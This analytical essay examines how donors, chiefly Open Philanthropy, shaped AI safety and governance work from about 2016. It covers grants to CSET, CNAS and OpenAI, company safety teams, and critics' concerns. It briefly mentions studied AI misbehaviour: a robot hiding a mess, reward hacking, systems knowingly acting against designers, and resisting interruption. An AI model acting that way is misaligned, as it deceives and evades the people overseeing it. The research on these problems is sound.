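Donors could also pay an established think tank to take up AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington already advised on defence when Open Philanthropy gave it $24,350 to explore possible projects on AI governance. In 2017 and 2018, Open Philanthropy also funded work there by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, and in 2020 it made two grants for work by Paul Scharre.

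Danzig's report *Technology Roulette* made the argument about superiority and security that Open Philanthropy later used to justify founding CSET. Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about the report, so their agreement is not entirely independent. Still, Danzig, a former Navy Secretary, could make the case to military officials with an authority that few people in AI risk work had.

CNAS would have existed without these grants, so their effect is easier to define. They could change what its staff wrote about. The drawback for a donor is that an established think tank can return to its other subjects when the grant ends. CSET cost far more, but AI was its main subject from the start.

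### Evidence of influence on government

The best-documented effect of CSET is that its people, including Matheny, went into government. Tarun Chhabra, lead author of a September 2020 CSET paper on open-source intelligence, was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council by September 2022, according to Brookings' *Global China* (2022). Saif Khan, who wrote much of CSET's research on chip supply chains, joined the council in April 2021.

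Citations are weaker evidence, because a writer who found a report useful may already have settled on the conclusion. CSET lists reports by the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the National Security Commission on AI among those that cited its research. Matheny was a member of the commission, so its citations are not independent. Murdick claimed that policymakers had relied on CSET's research to make decisions on key matters, but the announcement does not name any of those decisions.

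The export controls of October 2022 are the most plausible case of influence on policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted trade in advanced chips, computers containing them, and certain chipmaking equipment. *A Seismic Shift*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, calls this the most expansive export control action in decades.

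CSET had worked on semiconductor export controls for years. Its witnesses had told two Senate committees that controls on chipmaking equipment could be effective, and one witness had recommended them. In an interview for *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on the PRC*, published by the Asia research institute NBR, an expert praised CSET's work on "chokepoints", the steps in chip production that only a few suppliers can perform. In 2022 CSET published a report on the Chinese military's reliance on American chip technology, and two CSET experts called for a broad reform of export controls.

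CSET had recommended something close to part of the rule, and some of its former staff worked in the White House when the government issued it, so CSET likely had some influence. The evidence is weaker than for Carter's report because it includes no statement like Nunn's from the officials who made the decision. Washington was also becoming more hostile to China for other reasons, and the government might well have imposed some controls without CSET.

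On 27 October 2022, CNAS hosted the official in charge of the export controls to explain them, in *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*. The event shows that CNAS had access to him, but it could not have shaped the rule, which the government had announced almost three weeks earlier.

### Preparation for catastrophic risk or ordinary security research

CSET's defenders can argue that its work on broad subjects built trust and skill that later helped address catastrophic risk. If so, its people should have held useful positions by 2022–2023 and turned to catastrophic risk once politicians asked about it. If Open Philanthropy instead mostly funded ordinary security research, CSET should have mainly influenced policy towards China, and its former staff should have played no special part in the response to ChatGPT.

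The events of 2022 fit the second account better. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the chip controls by citing China's military modernization and surveillance, not the danger of losing control of AI. The controls may even have worked against one aim of the founding grant, to make an arms race less likely. They could slow a rival's progress and give safety research more time, but could also make cooperation with China harder. Open Philanthropy had been reluctant to back specific policies because of this kind of uncertainty about whether they would help or do harm.

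Open Philanthropy's own views also moved closer to those of the security establishment. In 2019 it had warned against the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority. Berger and Oehlsen later wrote that it was very important for democracies to keep their advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. The two positions are compatible but differ considerably in emphasis.

Muehlhauser would probably say that work on chips was relevant to catastrophic risk. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, he listed CSET's research on chip supply chains among the work since 2015 that had taught him most about the subject. He expected the most important decisions about AI to be made during a "crunch time" of perhaps 2 to 15 years, most likely beginning between 2025 and 2060. National security officials and possibly a few chip companies would be among those making the decisions, and he advised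 people to build credibility before then. His view deserves some weight because he wrote it before the 2022 controls, but he had also investigated the CSET grants himself.

Events in 2023 give the first account some support. That October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. The order identified those models by the amount of computing used to train them, a measure that people who had studied chips understood well. Ben Buchanan, one of CSET's founding fellows, was by then the White House's special adviser on AI.

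It is hard to say how much of this CSET made possible. Matheny had already held a senior intelligence post, and Buchanan was a Georgetown professor with a book on cybersecurity, so both could probably have reached the White House without it. CSET likely made more difference for younger analysts such as Khan, who had time there to study chip supply chains before the government needed someone who understood them.

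## Comparison with company safety teams

Karnofsky had worried that AI companies might make Open Philanthropy's grants unnecessary. In 2016 Google already employed a few safety researchers at DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, and at Google Brain, its own research group. OpenAI had one or two as well, but it was a nonprofit that relied on donations until 2019, when it created a for-profit arm to attract investors. Its early safety research is therefore poor evidence of what companies would have paid for without donors.

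### Team sizes

Farquhar's post for AI Impacts put the number of full-time equivalents at the end of 2016 at 3 to 4 for DeepMind and 0.5 to 1.5 (apparently each) for OpenAI and Google Brain. MIRI was still the largest technical group, with seven research fellows.

Google DeepMind's safety team reported in *AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind* (August 2024) that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. A reply to a reader put its size at 30 to 50 people, depending on where one draws the boundaries. These figures imply about 16 to 26 people at the end of 2022. If the team had grown by the same percentage each year since 2016, it would have had about 12 to 19 at the end of 2021. By May 2022 it was large enough to have separate subteams, which advertised jobs in *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*.

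At Google Brain, safety depended on a few individuals. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah worked on it there before leaving for OpenAI. Amodei became OpenAI's head of research but left at the end of 2020. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela, Olah and other former colleagues. At least seven of the founders came from OpenAI. Several had helped build GPT-3, so OpenAI lost more than safety researchers. Jan Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021 and rebuilt its work on alignment, the part of technical safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

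The 2023 figures in this table are McAleese's estimates.

| Team | End of 2016 | End of 2021 | 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 3–4 | 12–19 (interpolated) | 5–20 | 30–50 |
| OpenAI | 0.5–1.5 | – | 5–20 | – |
| Google Brain | 0.5–1.5 | – | Merged into DeepMind | – |
| Anthropic | Not yet founded | – | 10–40 | – |

McAleese's range for DeepMind is probably too low, since the team's growth rates imply 22 to 36 people by the end of 2023.

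### What the companies spent

These are Farquhar's estimates, at his assumed $300,000 per researcher.

| Year | Companies | Share of all spending | Share of technical safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $0.70 million | 21% | 30% |
| 2016 | $1.60 million | 24% | 34% |

At that cost per researcher, the companies employed the equivalent of 2.3 researchers in 2015 and 5.3 in 2016. The 2016 figure roughly matches their combined head count at the end of that year. But most of DeepMind's researchers had only just arrived, so the companies probably spent less than $1.6 million in 2016.

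McAleese estimated that four companies contributed $32 million in 2023, with a range of $19–54 million. He guessed the size of each safety team and the typical salary, then roughly doubled the salary to cover other costs. He chose this multiplier because total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. A simulation then combined the uncertain inputs, but multiplying the middle of each range by the cost per person gives almost the same total:

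| Company | Middle of team range | Cost per person | Cost of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 12.5 | $400,000 | $5.0 million |
| OpenAI | 12.5 | $600,000 | $7.5 million |
| Anthropic | 25 | $600,000 | $15.0 million |
| Conjecture, a London start-up | 10 | $300,000 | $3.0 million |
| Total | 60 | | $30.5 million |

McAleese estimated what these teams would have cost as nonprofits. He thought his figure of $32 million was probably too low, because companies spend much more on computing. It is 20 times Farquhar's figure for 2016, but more than half of it comes from Anthropic and Conjecture, which did not exist before 2021. It is also less than half of the $73 million McAleese recorded for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2022. During the supposed trough, company money was a useful supplement to donors' funding but far too small to replace it.

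Some of the donors also invested in AI companies. Tallinn invested early in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million and included Moskovitz. These investments do not appear in the grant records, and they make it hard to use Anthropic to show what would have happened without the donors.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) states, and Good Ventures confirms, that OpenAI would receive $30 million over three years, at $10 million a year, and that the money was not restricted to safety work. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another director.

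Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It believed that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely have far more influence over events than groups working only on reducing risk. It expected that being close to OpenAI would help it respond to situations it could not predict. It also hoped to make safety research more respectable and improve the career options of people who did it. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

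The grant was very large for its time. One year's instalment was about one and a half times what Farquhar estimated the whole field spent in 2016, and could have paid for 33 safety researchers at $300,000 each. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies total expenses of about $32 million. A full instalment would have covered nearly a third of that.

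Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had unusually close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, but it relied largely on its technical advisers' opinions in judging OpenAI to be one of the two leading organizations of its kind. It also consulted other AI laboratories and safety groups, which made it less dependent on those advisers, but its page does not report what they advised.

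Open Philanthropy planned a thorough review after three years to decide whether OpenAI was reducing the risks from AI, or whether the partnership was moving it toward doing so. It does not appear to have published a review or made another grant to OpenAI. This is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy was disappointed, because by 2020 OpenAI had investors and no longer needed a donor.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped start Anthropic. Helen Toner, formerly of Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2024), she said that Altman always had an innocuous-sounding excuse, and that after years of this the four directors no longer believed what he told them.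 OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. If her account is right, a board seat gave its holder much less oversight than Open Philanthropy had hoped for in 2017.

### Judgements of the grant

Critics objected to the grant at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, the real benefit was an endorsement, since Open Philanthropy was presenting itself as a supporter. OpenAI's 2017 budget suggests that the money did matter. The endorsement may also have mattered, by signalling to people worried about AI risk that OpenAI was a reasonable place to work.

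People later disputed whether the grant had sped up dangerous AI. Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for it, was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant. He thought it would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit arm sooner. He hoped that taking part had slowed progress slightly.

A reader disagreed, comparing AI research to drawing balls from an urn. If each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough, 30 draws give a 26% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰). If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, another 30 would raise its chance from 63% to 73%. If other donors would have given the same $30 million, the gain would be zero. So the disagreement is mostly about how easily OpenAI could have replaced the money. Moskovitz, who had watched another AI laboratory raise money while he was on its board, thought OpenAI would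 have found it easy, though he was judging his own grant.

Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but did not accept that OpenAI had been bad for the world overall. He thought it took the risks more seriously than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI's overall effect, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions.

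After Altman's return, Stephen Fowler argued in a 2024 LessWrong post, *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, that the people responsible for the grant should no longer make decisions about AI safety. He thought the grant had produced little influence over OpenAI, made its products look safer than they were and encouraged people to work there. One commenter pointed out that Altman's dismissal had looked as if it might last, and that critics would have judged the board seat differently if it had. Another thought the grant had been a great idea at the time but had probably done more harm than good. A third was surprised that Open Philanthropy's allies had not fought harder to keep the seat.

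The complaint about recruitment may be the most serious of these. If the grant led even a few excellent researchers to spend years making OpenAI's models more capable, their work could easily have mattered more than the $30 million. But nobody has shown how many people the grant swayed, and OpenAI was an attractive employer anyway. The evidence about influence over OpenAI is less favourable to Open Philanthropy. Its staff have suggested that the board seat led to good changes they cannot discuss, but outsiders cannot check this, and the directors' one public attempt to use their full power failed.

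### Research that companies had reason to fund

Company researchers wrote much of the period's most influential technical work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a landmark according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, had three authors from Google Brain, one from OpenAI and two from universities. It presented safety concerns as five research problems in terms that machine learning researchers could use, with a cleaning robot as the main example. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, or cover up a mess so that it can no longer see it.

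The donors had ties to this paper too. Its six authors included all four technical advisers who had helped Open Philanthropy review MIRI, and an FLI grant supported Christiano's part of the work.

A second paper followed in 2017, mostly from OpenAI and DeepMind, on learning from human preferences. The method works in a loop:

1. The system tries out some behaviour.
2. A person watches two short clips of it and picks the better one.
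3. A separate model learns to predict these choices and turns its predictions into a numerical reward.
4. The system trains to get more of that reward, and the person compares new clips.

The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. A programmer would have had trouble defining a backflip well. The method's later use in chatbots shows why a company would pay for it, since a system that does what its users want is a better product.

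DeepMind's work also overlapped with its commercial interests. *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* describes a Scalable Alignment Team that wanted to remove biases, factual errors and deception that people would normally miss. Its members had helped train and analyse Gopher, a large language model. The Alignment Team studied how a system might knowingly act against its designers' wishes, which was not yet much of a problem for Google's products. Google was therefore willing to fund at least some research with no obvious short-term return.

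In *AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind*, a team member explained that most of the safety work companies need for today's products has little relevance to the problems that catastrophic risk researchers usually study. If the team did only product safety work, research on those problems would probably progress about ten times more slowly. Google had other staff for product safety, so it could keep the two kinds of work separate.

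Companies had much less reason to fund MIRI's mathematics, which led to no product and had few admirers in machine learning. They also had little reason to pay for advice to governments on restricting AI companies, or for training people who would work for a competitor or a regulator. Farquhar's 2016 estimate includes $1.5 million for AI strategy but lists company spending only under technical safety. Companies did fund some policy work, such as OpenAI's contribution to the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. But a company's own staff cannot check it independently, even if they are excellent. ARC's early tests of GPT-4, for example, needed both OpenAI's permission and testers whom OpenAI did not employ.

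### Researchers who moved to companies

Farquhar noticed in early 2017 that several key researchers had already left MIRI, FLI and FHI for DeepMind and OpenAI. Others followed:

| Person | Earlier position or support | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria Krakovna | Co-founder of FLI | DeepMind, from 2016 |
| Paul Christiano | FLI grant, adviser to Open Philanthropy | OpenAI, 2017–2021 |
| Jan Leike | FHI | DeepMind, then OpenAI from 2021 |
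| Miles Brundage | FHI | OpenAI, from 2018 |
| Rohin Shah | CHAI | DeepMind, by 2021 |
| Allan Dafoe | Founder of GovAI | DeepMind, from 2021 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic, by 2025 |

These moves show that donors supported people whom companies later wanted, but not how much safety research the donors added. If ten donor-funded researchers join companies that would otherwise have hired seven other people for the same work, the donors have added three company posts, plus whatever the ten do better than the other seven would have. DeepMind had some demand for safety researchers independent of the donors. Its co-founder Shane Legg was worried about AI risk before the main donors started funding work on it, and in 2024 he was still the safety team's executive sponsor.

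The nonprofits could not compete on pay. McAleese put the median OpenAI salary in 2023 at $290,000, more than AI Impacts had spent on its entire operation in 2021. Most of the nonprofits still grew, which suggests that companies were not emptying them of staff, and new technical groups were forming faster by 2021. MIRI did lose most of its engineers, but because its research had failed.

Moves to companies thinned the senior staff of a few nonprofits more than they shrank the nonprofit sector. Dafoe, GovAI's founder, went to DeepMind in the same year that GovAI became independent, and a founder is much harder to replace than a junior researcher. People also moved in the other direction. Christiano left OpenAI to start ARC, where he could work on theory that OpenAI had less reason to support. On balance, donors seem to have supplied companies with people more than companies drained the nonprofits,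 partly because donors kept paying for newcomers.

### How durable the company teams were

OpenAI's safety work has been the least stable. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to find ways to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. If OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, as the computing used to train leading models had done, the promised amount would be less than 0.1% of what it had in 2027.

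OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike resigned, and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic to continue his research. That October, as Brundage left, OpenAI also disbanded the AGI Readiness team he headed, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for advanced AI.

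DeepMind is the best evidence that a company could sustain this work. Its current team grew out of the earlier Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams, according to *AGI safety and alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, and by 2024 it was about ten times as large as in 2016. Google's profits paid for it throughout, so it didn't depend on grants. But Google could afford the team partly because it cost so little compared with the rest of the company's research. The team's survival is therefore weak evidence of what Google would do if safety became expensive.

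A team can also survive without much power. The DeepMind team led the writing of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a plan for testing models for dangerous abilities and responding to them. In *AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind*, the team agreed with critics that the framework contained no commitments, because the science was still too immature, and pointed to the tests it had already run. In a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Shah, by then the head of the team, thought that putting safety work into practice among a leading AI company's competing demands was harder than working out what needed doing.

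Since joining Anthropic, Karnofsky has made a more hopeful case for working inside companies. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he argued that a leading company can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, try out policies that regulators could later require, and collect data on what advanced AI can do. The first two benefits depend on people outside the company who are ready to copy its methods or turn its policies into rules. From 2016 to 2021, donors funded most of the independent groups preparing people to do this.

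## Publication and grant data on the range of research agendas

Donors mattered most for work that no company wanted to pay for, so their preferences could easily have decided which ideas researchers kept pursuing. Researchers can differ in their methods, in their assumptions about how a catastrophe would happen, and in where they live and work. A field may vary widely in one of these respects and little in another. For example, researchers at fifty universities could all be using the same method.

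### Channeling in the civil rights movement

Sociologists call it "channeling" when donors steer a movement towards moderate goals and professional organizations. The classic study is by Jenkins and Eckert (1986), who compared newspaper reports of black protest in the United States with records of grants to civil rights groups. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of sociology lecture slides, summarizes their results. Foundation funding followed protest. It favoured moderate organizations, especially after the mid-1960s, and fell after 1973, when disruptive protest had declined. Walker writes in *Beyond Channeling and Professionalization* that most of the support went to professional groups such as the NAACP Legal Defense and Education Fund rather than to grassroots ones.

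In the study, some foundations gave to groups they knew to be militant, apparently to help them, and the money did not seem to distract activists from the more radical "Black power" agenda. The study therefore does not show that donors simply tamed the movement.

Walker describes two common explanations for channeling. Wealthy donors may choose moderate groups to protect their own position, or groups may become more moderate and professional because they need grants to survive and only groups with professional staff can meet a foundation's reporting requirements. Donors can also change what a group works on. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Megan Ming Francis of the University of Washington argued that philanthropy moved the NAACP from its early focus on lynching and mob violence to lawsuits over education.

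If the same thing happened in AI risk work, we would expect most of the money to have gone to university centres, think tanks and companies, and very little to campaigners. We would also expect researchers to have adjusted their topics to suit the donors.

The comparison is weakened by the lack of a mass protest movement around AI in 2016–2021 for donors to moderate. A closer parallel may be Walker's example, taken from the sociologist Tim Bartley, of foundations that coordinated their grants to build a system for certifying forest products. They did not fund groups that might have boycotted timber companies, but Bartley found that they created a new sector and brought about real change. Donors to AI risk work were also building something new, and they too could decline to fund whatever they thought unhelpful.

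### Papers from outside the donors' network

Riedel and Deibel (2020), in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, compiled the most careful catalogue of the field's research. ("TAI" stands for transformative AI.) They included a paper only if concern about transformative AI had motivated it and it had something substantial to tell other researchers about safety. A paper that the authors would probably have written anyway did not qualify. Riedel and Deibel tried to find all the formal research that 17 "safety organizations" had produced since 2016, which came to about 360 items. For technical papers in the last two years, they also gave totals that include everyone else:

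| Technical papers | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| From the safety organizations | 73 | 50 |
| From elsewhere | 19 | 32 |
| Total | 92 | 82 |
| Share from elsewhere | 21% | 39% |

These shares are only a rough guide to how much research came from outside the donors' network. The 17 organizations include DeepMind, although Google paid for its research. They do not include Open Philanthropy, so a professor whose only link to the field was an Open Philanthropy grant counts as an outsider. Outside papers were also harder to find, because Riedel and Deibel could ask the organizations for lists of their publications but found most other papers by going through existing reviews.

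They could not explain the fall in 2020 and warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. The pandemic and delays in reporting new papers may have contributed. Researchers may also have been writing more blog posts, since including these raises the total from 125 to 161. The database also captures little of MIRI's later research, because MIRI had stopped publishing most of it. The few formal MIRI papers dated 2020 had appeared as preprints years earlier.

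Under a much broader definition of safety, almost all safety research came from outside the donors' network. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University trained a machine learning model to identify safety articles in a very large collection of research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that about 30,000 safety articles were published between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. That is about 5,000 a year, while the 17 safety organizations averaged about 72.

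But ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that the definition covers anything commonly linked to AI safety or security, and that the model sometimes includes articles by mistake. The main topics include gender bias, algorithmic fairness and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a system learns from. Researchers would have written most of these articles even if nobody had worried about catastrophe, which is why Riedel and Deibel would have left them out.

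*How much of ML research is about AI safety* falls between these two in its definition but covers only papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences. Its authors had a language model read the title and abstract of every paper from 2019 onwards. They excluded work on fairness and ordinary reliability. Of the 11,044 papers from 2019–2021, 66 (0.6%) were about safety. In 2019, four of the nine safety papers had no detectable connection to the safety organizations and funders on the authors' list.

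Open Philanthropy dominated the donor acknowledgements in these papers. Between 2019 and 2026, 120 safety papers credited it, while 10 credited the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 credited FLI. Still, those 120 are only about 5% of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text could be retrieved. Most of the 2,300 date from after 2023, when many researchers without any link to the donors were entering the field.

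In 2019, probably at least a fifth of research motivated by concern about catastrophe came from outside the donors' network. The share could have been much higher if the database is missing many outside papers.

### Topics and methods

Several attempts to map the field's topics suggest that its methods were fairly varied. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports that a data-driven survey by Kirchner and colleagues found five clusters of alignment research:

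- **Agent alignment** deals with systems that act in a real or simulated environment, usually after reinforcement learning.
- **Tool alignment** deals with systems that do not act by themselves, such as image classifiers and language models.
- **Foundations** is theoretical work meant to guide the rest.
- **Value alignment** is about finding out what people want and stopping AI systems from acting against it.
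- **AI governance** covers the social and political side.

The team's summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* (2022), suggests that funders could find neglected areas by comparing these clusters with other maps of the field. However, a topic map cannot show how much money each cluster received, and a cluster may contain many papers that repeat the same idea.

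Some agendas had very few researchers. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* lists a theoretical project, started in 2019, with about two full-time researchers. They studied what kinds of systems a selection process such as training tends to produce. A project of this size could continue on a few small grants, and a large funder might never have heard of it.

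Ordinary academic incentives also narrowed the field. In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched three databases for papers published between 1985 and 2019 on 11 topics. Interpretability, the study of why a system produces the output it does, contributed most to the growth in papers. They thought near-term uses in medicine, transport and robotics were driving the popular topics. There were far fewer papers on two topics closer to long-term worries, reward hacking (a system getting its reward without doing the task) and interruptibility (whether people can safely switch a system off). Policy had hardly any papers before 2018, and Juric and colleagues complained of a severe lack of concrete proposals even after that.

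They did not read all the papers, and some research on the rarer topics may have gone unpublished. But if their explanation is right, researchers who depended on ordinary academic funding had good reason to avoid the problems that donors cared most about. Donors may have narrowed the field in some ways, but they probably widened the range of work on methods with no near-term use.

### The request for deep learning projects

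The clearest documented case of steering came at the end of the period. In August 2021 Open Philanthropy asked for comments on a draft request for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems. It was open to most changes but said it was unlikely to add or remove research directions. The final request, which Bergal (2021) posted as *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, had four:

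1. Measuring and forecasting risks.
2. Improving the human feedback that people use to train AI systems.
3. Interpretability.
4. Making AI truthful and honest.

Open Philanthropy's request for proposals was open to anyone, including people in companies and people with no institution. It offered up to $1 million over two years, but proposals had to fit one of Open Philanthropy's research directions. Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead wrote in a draft of the request that researchers would probably pursue these directions more fruitfully if they understood the pair's views about alignment risk. It is reasonable for a funder to want this, and applicants could understand those views without accepting them, but they could still easily conclude that a proposal based on a different view was less likely to be funded.

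Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists $14,459,002 in awards dated April 2022. That was more than a fifth of the $66 million Open Philanthropy had awarded across all its smaller AI grants in the previous seven years. Open Philanthropy later put the total at $15,700,072, and Good Ventures' page for the same awards gives $16,604,737 and lists more recipients.

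The first version of the list names 24 people, 22 of whom come under the four directions. Twenty belonged to 18 institutions, nearly all universities. The request therefore brought money to many places that had no centre for AI risk work. Ruth Fong, who had been an Open Philanthropy fellow, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had done research with CHAI, already had links to the field. Many of the other recipients were established professors of machine learning or language processing.

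The awards had a much narrower geographic range. All 18 institutions were in the United States or Canada, although the longer list adds one in Israel. For comparison, ETO's *AI safety* counts 6,772 articles with Chinese authors between 2019 and 2024, 2,588 with German authors and 2,327 with Indian authors. Most of those articles were unrelated to catastrophe, but they show that many people with relevant skills worked in countries the request hardly reached.

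It is unclear how far the request changed anyone's research. A professor who already studied interpretability could have used the money to continue, while another may have turned to truthfulness because of the grant. Only the second case would be channeling, meaning that donors changed what people worked on. Distinguishing the two would require comparing recipients' papers before and after 2022 with those of rejected applicants, whose names Open Philanthropy has not published.

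### Open Philanthropy's grants by agenda

Berger and Oehlsen say Open Philanthropy's grantees disagreed with one another because it let them choose their own approach. Their specific examples date from after 2021. In one, Open Philanthropy funded two groups that reached opposite conclusions about whether language models help people make biological weapons. In another, it gave the top prize in its essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its own thinking.

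The grants of 2016–2021 are a better test. The next table sorts 16 of them by agenda, using award amounts from Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' records. It covers the six large awards to the Georgetown centre, OpenAI and CHAI, four grants to MIRI, four classes of the AI fellowship, and small grants to FLI and BERI. The largest MIRI grant, awarded in April 2020, was $7,703,750 over two years. The table omits FHI's large 2018 award because FHI worked on so many subjects.

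| Agenda | Recipient | Grants | Awarded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and technology policy | Georgetown centre | 3 | $101.9 million | 59% |
| Influence on a leading AI developer | OpenAI | 1 | $30.0 million | 17% |
| Machines that learn what people want | CHAI, and BERI's work with it | 3 | $18.3 million | 11% |
| Mathematical theory, and later secret research | MIRI | 4 | $14.6 million | 9% |
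| Machine learning research of the student's choice | AI fellows | 4 | $6.9 million | 4% |
| Open call for technical proposals | FLI | 1 | $0.1 million | Under 1% |
| Public campaigns or slowing AI development | None | 0 | $0 | 0% |

This non-random sample contains about four-fifths of the money that Open Philanthropy awarded for AI risk in these years but only about a seventh of the grants. It is good evidence of where most of the money went but not of the full range of ideas, because the roughly 90 small grants it omits could include approaches that do not appear here.

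Open Philanthropy's claim is fairly well supported on methods. MIRI's mathematicians, CHAI's machine learning researchers and Georgetown's security analysts used very different methods, and Open Philanthropy kept funding MIRI even though its own reviewers had been unimpressed. It also funded researchers who disagreed about the nature of the risk. Eric Drexler's work on AI services at FHI, which received one of Open Philanthropy's largest grants, challenged the picture of a single powerful agent that Bostrom and MIRI had popularized.

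The amounts were unequal, however, with MIRI receiving about half as much as OpenAI and about a seventh as much as the Georgetown centre. The four technical directions in the 2021 request also all assumed that studying deep learning systems would help with far more capable AI. This was a sensible assumption, and the progress of language models has since made it look better. If it had been wrong, much of that research would have been wrong for the same reason.

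### Public advocacy and slowing AI

None of the 16 grants paid for a public campaign or an attempt to slow AI development. At Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky thought publicity could provoke premature regulation, and Muehlhauser was unsure whether slower progress would make the world safer. These were serious reasons not to fund such work, but they were the judgements of a few people at the organization that supplied most of the money. Someone who disagreed would have had trouble finding another donor as large.

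Work to explain the risk to the public received a little money. Open Philanthropy's *Daniel Dewey AI Alignment Projects 2022* records a $175,000 grant to Dewey, partly to continue work on a website about the global risk from AI, following a grant in May 2021. Dewey was a former Open Philanthropy programme officer, so the grant is weak evidence that it was open to outside campaigners.

Open Philanthropy's priorities later changed. The work Berger and Oehlsen now consider valuable includes building broad public awareness of AI's risks, high-quality journalism, and proposals to make large AI developers adopt safety practices. This suggests that the early gap reflected a judgement about timing more than a permanent objection to publicity.

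The lack of grants for campaigns could mean that Open Philanthropy rejected applications or that hardly anyone applied. Channeling by donors could produce either result, because people are less likely to start a group if they expect nobody to fund it. But people who worried about AI in 2016 were often academics or engineers, and many of them might have preferred research to campaigning regardless of what donors wanted to fund.

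The civil rights movement also gives some reason to doubt that avoiding confrontation was best even for the moderates. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in 1984 that funding for moderate black organizations rose between 1950 and 1970, and concluded that pressure from more radical groups had helped to raise it. Nobody knows whether a louder campaign about AI would have raised funding for university centres and think tanks. The 2023 call for a pause came from FLI, which had received Buterin's cryptocurrency two years earlier and was much less dependent on Open Philanthropy than most of the field.

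## Interviews, press investigations and critics on legitimacy

Open Philanthropy could turn down any approach it thought unhelpful, and few other donors could have replaced its money. This has led critics to complain that a handful of rich people set a public agenda, that researchers who depended on their grants could not safely criticize them, that one community decided among its own members who counted as an expert, and that advisers paid by the donors gained influence over government that the public could not see. Critics often make these complaints together, but each needs its own evidence.

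### Criticizing the funder

In late 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER published a paper on how researchers study threats to humanity. They criticized the field's most influential approach, which they called "techno-utopian", for building moral values into its analysis of risk. They thought, for example, that its proponents were too quick to dismiss the option of not developing a dangerous technology.

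Cremer described the paper's reception in a forum post, *Democratising Risk*. She and Kemp had written 28 versions and shown the paper to more than 20 reviewers, choosing about half of them because they were likely to be sceptical. She wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it, and that some people had tried to stop them from publishing it, mostly for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars had warned them in private that anyone who criticized effective altruism's central figures might be unable to get money from Open Philanthropy and similar sources.

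Cremer and Kemp had seen their colleagues' fear at first hand, but Cremer said they did not know whether it was justified. Several funders replied that it was not. A commenter speaking for Open Philanthropy was glad they had published the paper and wrote that whoever gave the warning had not spoken for the organization. The head of Effective Altruism Funds said he was interested in funding critiques, and William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, offered to pay for critical work himself.

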